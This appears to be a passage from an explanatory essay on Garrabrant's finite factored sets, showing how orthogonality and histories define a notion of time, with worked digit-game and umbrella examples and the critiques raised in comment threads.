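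The commenter noticed that the two readings are nearly equivalent. If U has at least two parts and the agent can ensure each of them, it can also prevent each of them by ensuring a different one. This remains true after merging parts, as long as at least two remain. The only exception is the partition with W as its only part. Every agent with at least one option can ensure W, but no agent can prevent it if there is at least one possible environment.

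The collection is well behaved apart from that trivial case, but it is still a set of pairs rather than an ordering of events, and Garrabrant's comment doesn't give a rule for turning the pairs into an ordering. The pairs also describe time only as it appears in one agent's choices. Zoe's digit has a place in Yosef's frontier because he can use it when he picks the third digit but not when he picks the first. If he never saw her digit, his choices wouldn't show whether she had picked it before or after his last move.

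## From frames to finite factored sets

Garrabrant began looking for what frames were missing as soon as he finished the series in late 2020, as he describes in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview. He had wanted to derive notions such as time, but every frame starts with a function from A × E to worlds, and he came to think that this function "was itself derived, but not treated that way". The function is a relation that pairs each (a, e) with exactly one world, and he wanted a similar account of A × E. Treating a set as a product assumes that one can change the agent's part without changing the environment's, and he asked what makes that possible.

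Garrabrant first worked with pairs of partitions in which every answer to one question is compatible with every answer to the other. Yosef's game shows why this isn't enough. All four combinations of first and second digit occur, but if Zoe is copying, changing the first digit also changes the second. Garrabrant's stronger condition, orthogonality, rules this out and became the basis of a new theory, finite factored sets. In August 2021 he wrote that this theory captures a meaningful notion of time, while the theory of frames "mostly fails at this goal".

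### Why coarse facts should be able to come first

He had a second motive, which MIRI's *Saving Time* set out in May 2021. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Physically, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent decides. But it does so because of what the agent will decide, which suggests a "logical" time in which the decision comes first. Combining the two orders creates a loop. Ordinary choices have a milder version of the problem, since an agent picks an action because of its consequences, and the action then causes them.

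*Saving Time* suggests breaking such loops by separating a thing from an abstract model of it. The agent's rough model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the detailed consequences. This requires that a coarse version of a fact can come before the detailed version. Pearl's diagrams handle this badly, because the coarse fact is a function of the detailed one and the natural arrow therefore runs from detailed to coarse.

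### Factors, history and order

A factored set is a finite set together with partitions of it, called factors, such that choosing one part from every factor always determines exactly one element. Every factor must have at least two parts. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) lists the four ways to factor a set of four elements. One uses a single factor with four parts, and the other three use two factors with two parts each.

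The four umbrella worlds illustrate the last three. Three questions each split these worlds into two pairs: is it raining, is there an umbrella, and does the umbrella match the weather? The answers to any two determine the third, so any two can serve as the factors.

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part an element lies in. A smallest set always exists because if two sets of factors each determine the part, the factors they share do too. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. A partition X is before a partition Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor.

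Suppose the factors are the weather and the match, as if someone looked out of the window and decided only whether to match the weather. The weather's history then contains only the weather factor, and the umbrella's history contains both factors, so the weather is strictly before the umbrella. If the factors are instead the weather and the umbrella, as if someone chose without looking outside, neither is before the other, and both are strictly before the match.

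This definition has the property that *Saving Time* requires. If X is coarser than Y, any factors that settle Y also settle X, so X is before Y, although not always strictly. An equivalent definition, which doesn't use histories, is that X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. The two definitions agree because if X's history contains a factor that Y's history lacks, that factor is itself a partition orthogonal to Y but not to X. Garrabrant regards the second definition as natural even outside the theory of factored sets.

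### Inferring the order of two facts

The order above depends on the choice of factors, but *Finite Factored Sets* shows that one can sometimes infer the order without knowing the factors. Let X and Y be two yes-or-no questions, and let Z be X xor Y, the question of whether their answers differ. If X is orthogonal to Z, then X is before Y.

The proof uses the fact that the history of two partitions taken together is the union of their histories. The answers to Y and Z determine the answer to X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's or Z's. X and Z are orthogonal, so none of these factors is in Z's history. They are all in Y's, which means X is before Y.

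Suppose that Z is non-trivial, meaning both answers are possible, and that X and Y have the same history. The answers to X and Y determine the answer to Z, so Z's history lies inside this shared history. But Z's history has no factor in common with X's, so it must be empty. Only a trivial partition has an empty history, which contradicts the assumption that Z is non-trivial. X and Y therefore have different histories, so X is strictly before Y.

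In the umbrella example, this means the weather comes first if it is orthogonal to whether the umbrella matches it. The argument applies to every model, where a model is a factored set S with a function from S to the observed worlds. S can contain details that are missing from those worlds. Pearl's method can't order two correlated variables on its own, and it wouldn't normally count "X xor Y" as a variable.

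Statistical independence can be evidence of orthogonality. Garrabrant proved that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Independence in a single distribution is weaker evidence, as the commenter cousin_it pointed out under *Finite Factored Sets*. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Because each has probability 1/2, X is independent of X xor Y, however strongly height and age are correlated. Treating this independence as orthogonality would put height strictly before age, and by the same reasoning age strictly before height, so no factored set can fit these supposed orthogonalities.

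Garrabrant replied that one should generally avoid probabilities of exactly 1/2 here, because they produce coincidental independence that a slight change in the probabilities would destroy. He hoped to handle such cases by adding symmetries to the theory as a second source of independence. Avoiding probabilities of 1/2 is a real restriction, since people often assign equal probabilities when they have no reason to favour one outcome.

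### Yosef and Zoe with two factors, then three

Yosef's eight worlds are too few to show the order of play. If the three digits are the factors, they are all orthogonal and none comes before another. A better model has one element for each pair of policies. Yosef has eight policies and Zoe has four, so S has 32 elements, and a function maps each pair to the three-digit number it produces.

We can factor these 32 elements into Yosef's whole policy and Zoe's policy, or split Yosef's factor into his first choice and his later rule, which is one of "0", "1", "copy" and "negate". The histories are then:

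| | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | Yosef | first choice |
| Second digit | Yosef, Zoe | first choice, Zoe |
| Third digit | Yosef, Zoe | first choice, Zoe, later rule |

With two factors, the first digit is strictly before the other two, but the second and third have the same history. With three factors, the digits are in the order they are played.

Garrabrant notes that a two-factor model is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent. This helps explain why frames represent time poorly. Two factors allow only four histories: neither factor, the first, the second, or both. A single frame can therefore put at most two non-trivial facts in strict order, however long the game lasts.

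He adds that a multiplicative subagent gives a three-factor model, in which one factor is the subagent and that factor together with a second is the larger agent. In the table, the later rule is the subagent, and the first choice and later rule together are Yosef. This subagent is smaller than the Yosef of the sixteen-row frame, whose plans cover both possible first digits. Using those sixteen plans as the third factor would give 2 × 16 × 4 = 128 elements and the same order of digits.

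The order still depends on who can react to whom. If Yosef couldn't see Zoe's digit, the third digit's history would contain only his later choice. The third digit would then be orthogonal to the other two digits, neither before nor after them.

### Agents and observation without a frame

Factored sets keep the partitions of the earlier theory but no longer treat agent and environment as basic. Any partition can play the part of an agent, with its parts as the options. Another partition represents the outcome, meaning everything the agent cares about. Under *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant explains what it takes for an agent A to observe an event E:

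- A is orthogonal to the question of whether E holds;
- given that E does not hold, A is orthogonal to the outcome.

The agent can safely choose as if E were true if its choice doesn't affect whether E holds and, when E doesn't hold, makes no difference to anything that matters. The second condition uses a conditional version of history, which also includes any factors that the given event links together. For example, given that two coin flips match, the history of the first flip includes both coins.

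The example of the person at the window can be modeled with three factors: the weather, what to do in rain, and what to do in sun. The choice of what to do in rain observes the rain, because it doesn't affect the weather and changes nothing when it's sunny. The whole agent doesn't observe the rain in this sense, since its plan for sunny weather matters when it isn't raining. But it does observe the weather as a partition, because it splits into two choices that each observe one kind of weather. The person who chooses without seeing the weather makes a single choice that matters in both rain and sun, which can't be split this way.

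As before, observing doesn't mean perceiving. The powerless bystander still observes everything, because a choice with one option has an empty history and is therefore orthogonal to everything. In a transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the money is there but doesn't observe this, because its choice affects whether the predictor put the money there.

Garrabrant also redefines subagents. On AXRP he calls C a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to the world given D, meaning that once you know what D does, you learn nothing more about the world from what C does. A team member who affects the outside world only through the team's official decisions meets this condition. The definition still holds if C and the world swap places, which the interviewer, Daniel Filan, found strange. Garrabrant accepted that the translation from frames might lose something, but he didn't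 want to have to decide which partitions count as agents. He also said he felt "a little more confused" about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets.

Frames remained in use for other purposes. The September 2021 paper by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presents only "a fragment" of the theory. Its introduction uses commitment, the additive picture, to represent an agent at different times, whereas the 2020 post does so by externalizing a series of partitions.

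### Is "before" really about time?

Under this definition, coarse facts are never later than detailed ones, and cousin_it objected to this. Suppose Bob opens ten envelopes with numbers inside and tells Alice three of the numbers. Her knowledge depends on three factors and his on ten, including her three, so her knowledge is strictly before his, even though she got it from him. The result is the same if Alice opens her three envelopes first and tells Bob, or if they never speak. To cousin_it, the relation therefore seemed to mean only that one thing "depends on fewer basic facts" than another.

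In a second example, Alice reads three numbers, passes them on to Bob and keeps a fourth to herself. Bob then opens seven more envelopes. Her knowledge isn't before his, because his doesn't depend on the fourth number. If she later forgets that number, her remaining knowledge is before his. cousin_it wrote that by forgetting, Alice "travels back in time".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, partly defended the definition. The contents of three envelopes do seem to come before the contents of all ten, and if Alice could misread a number, what she perceives is no longer the same as what is in the envelopes. Similarly, if Bob tells her the numbers and she might mishear him, what she hears depends on an extra factor, so what he says comes strictly before what she hears, as one would expect. The odd results come from perfect copies, which a factored set doesn't distinguish from the originals.

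Garrabrant partly agreed with the objection, and said it was part of the reason he spoke of time rather than causality. He regarded Alice's knowledge as nothing more than the information in it, and accepted that the resulting order can disagree with physical time. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, he replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then suggested that we should expect more reasoners to know X but not Y than Y but not X, because ways of learning Y tend to reveal enough to work out X. This prediction is usable, but it is about what reasoners are likely to know, and would hold even if X and Y happened at the same moment.

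He also pointed to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. In *Finite Factored Sets* he takes the set of all possible runs and uses the starting state of each cell as a factor. A cell's history is a block of nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. A cell at one step is strictly before a cell at a later step if its block lies inside the later cell's block, much as past light cones are nested in physics.

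But this result depends on using the starting states as factors. When cousin_it asked whether other factors could put a later step before an earlier one, Garrabrant agreed that there is "an obnoxious number of factorizations", with different orders. Yosef's game has the same problem. Its 32 elements can also be factored by these four questions:

- What is the third digit?
- Do the first and third digits match?
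- What is Zoe's policy?
- Does Yosef's later rule use Zoe's digit?

The answers determine exactly one element. The first two answers give Yosef's first digit, and Zoe's policy then gives the second digit. If Yosef's rule ignores her digit, the rule must be "0" or "1", whichever matches the third digit. If it uses her digit, the rule is "copy" when the second and third digits match and "negate" when they don't. The third digit's history now contains one factor, the first digit's contains two, and the second digit's contains three. The third digit therefore comes first, followed by the first digit and then the second. This order is wrong, but the definition of a factored set doesn't exclude it, and neither did the test for frames.

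Garrabrant answers that probabilities can favour one set of factors. His example has two cells, X and Y. At each step X stays the same and Y becomes X xor Y. Suppose the cells start out independent and Y is alive with probability 0.2. After one step, Y is alive with probability 0.2 if X is dead and 0.8 if X is alive, so the cells are no longer independent and can't serve as factors. This makes the starting state special, but after a second step Y returns to its starting value and the cells are independent again. Garrabrant had said that any later independent facts would only restate what was true at the start. The method can therefore identify a set of basic facts, but it can't tell when they occurred if the same information reappears later.

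### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, restate the theory in terms of random variables and call its order "structural time". They also explain the order more clearly. If X is before Y and the values of the factors become known one at a time, X is never settled later than Y, whatever the sequence. Both may be settled at the same time, even if X is strictly before Y. For example, all three digits are settled together if Yosef's first choice is the last factor to become known.

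The paper connects this order to causal diagrams through a construction that turns any diagram into a factored set. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. One variable is then strictly before another exactly when it is the other's ancestor in the diagram. In a diagram where the first digit affects the second and the second affects the third, the first digit gets one factor and each of the others gets two. These five two-part factors give 2⁵ = 32 elements, which are the 32 pairs of policies in Yosef's game. If the first digit also affects the third directly, the third gets four factors, and the set has the same 128 elements that came from using sixteen plans.

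The construction gives the right order because the diagram already contains it. It extends that order from the variables in the diagram to every question about the digits, including whether two of them match. The paper mentions agents only in its closing discussion, where Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a theory of causality across levels of description might help explain systems whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences. Garrabrant hoped to unravel this loop in *Saving Time*, but the paper doesn't develop the idea or return to what an agent can choose, control or observe.
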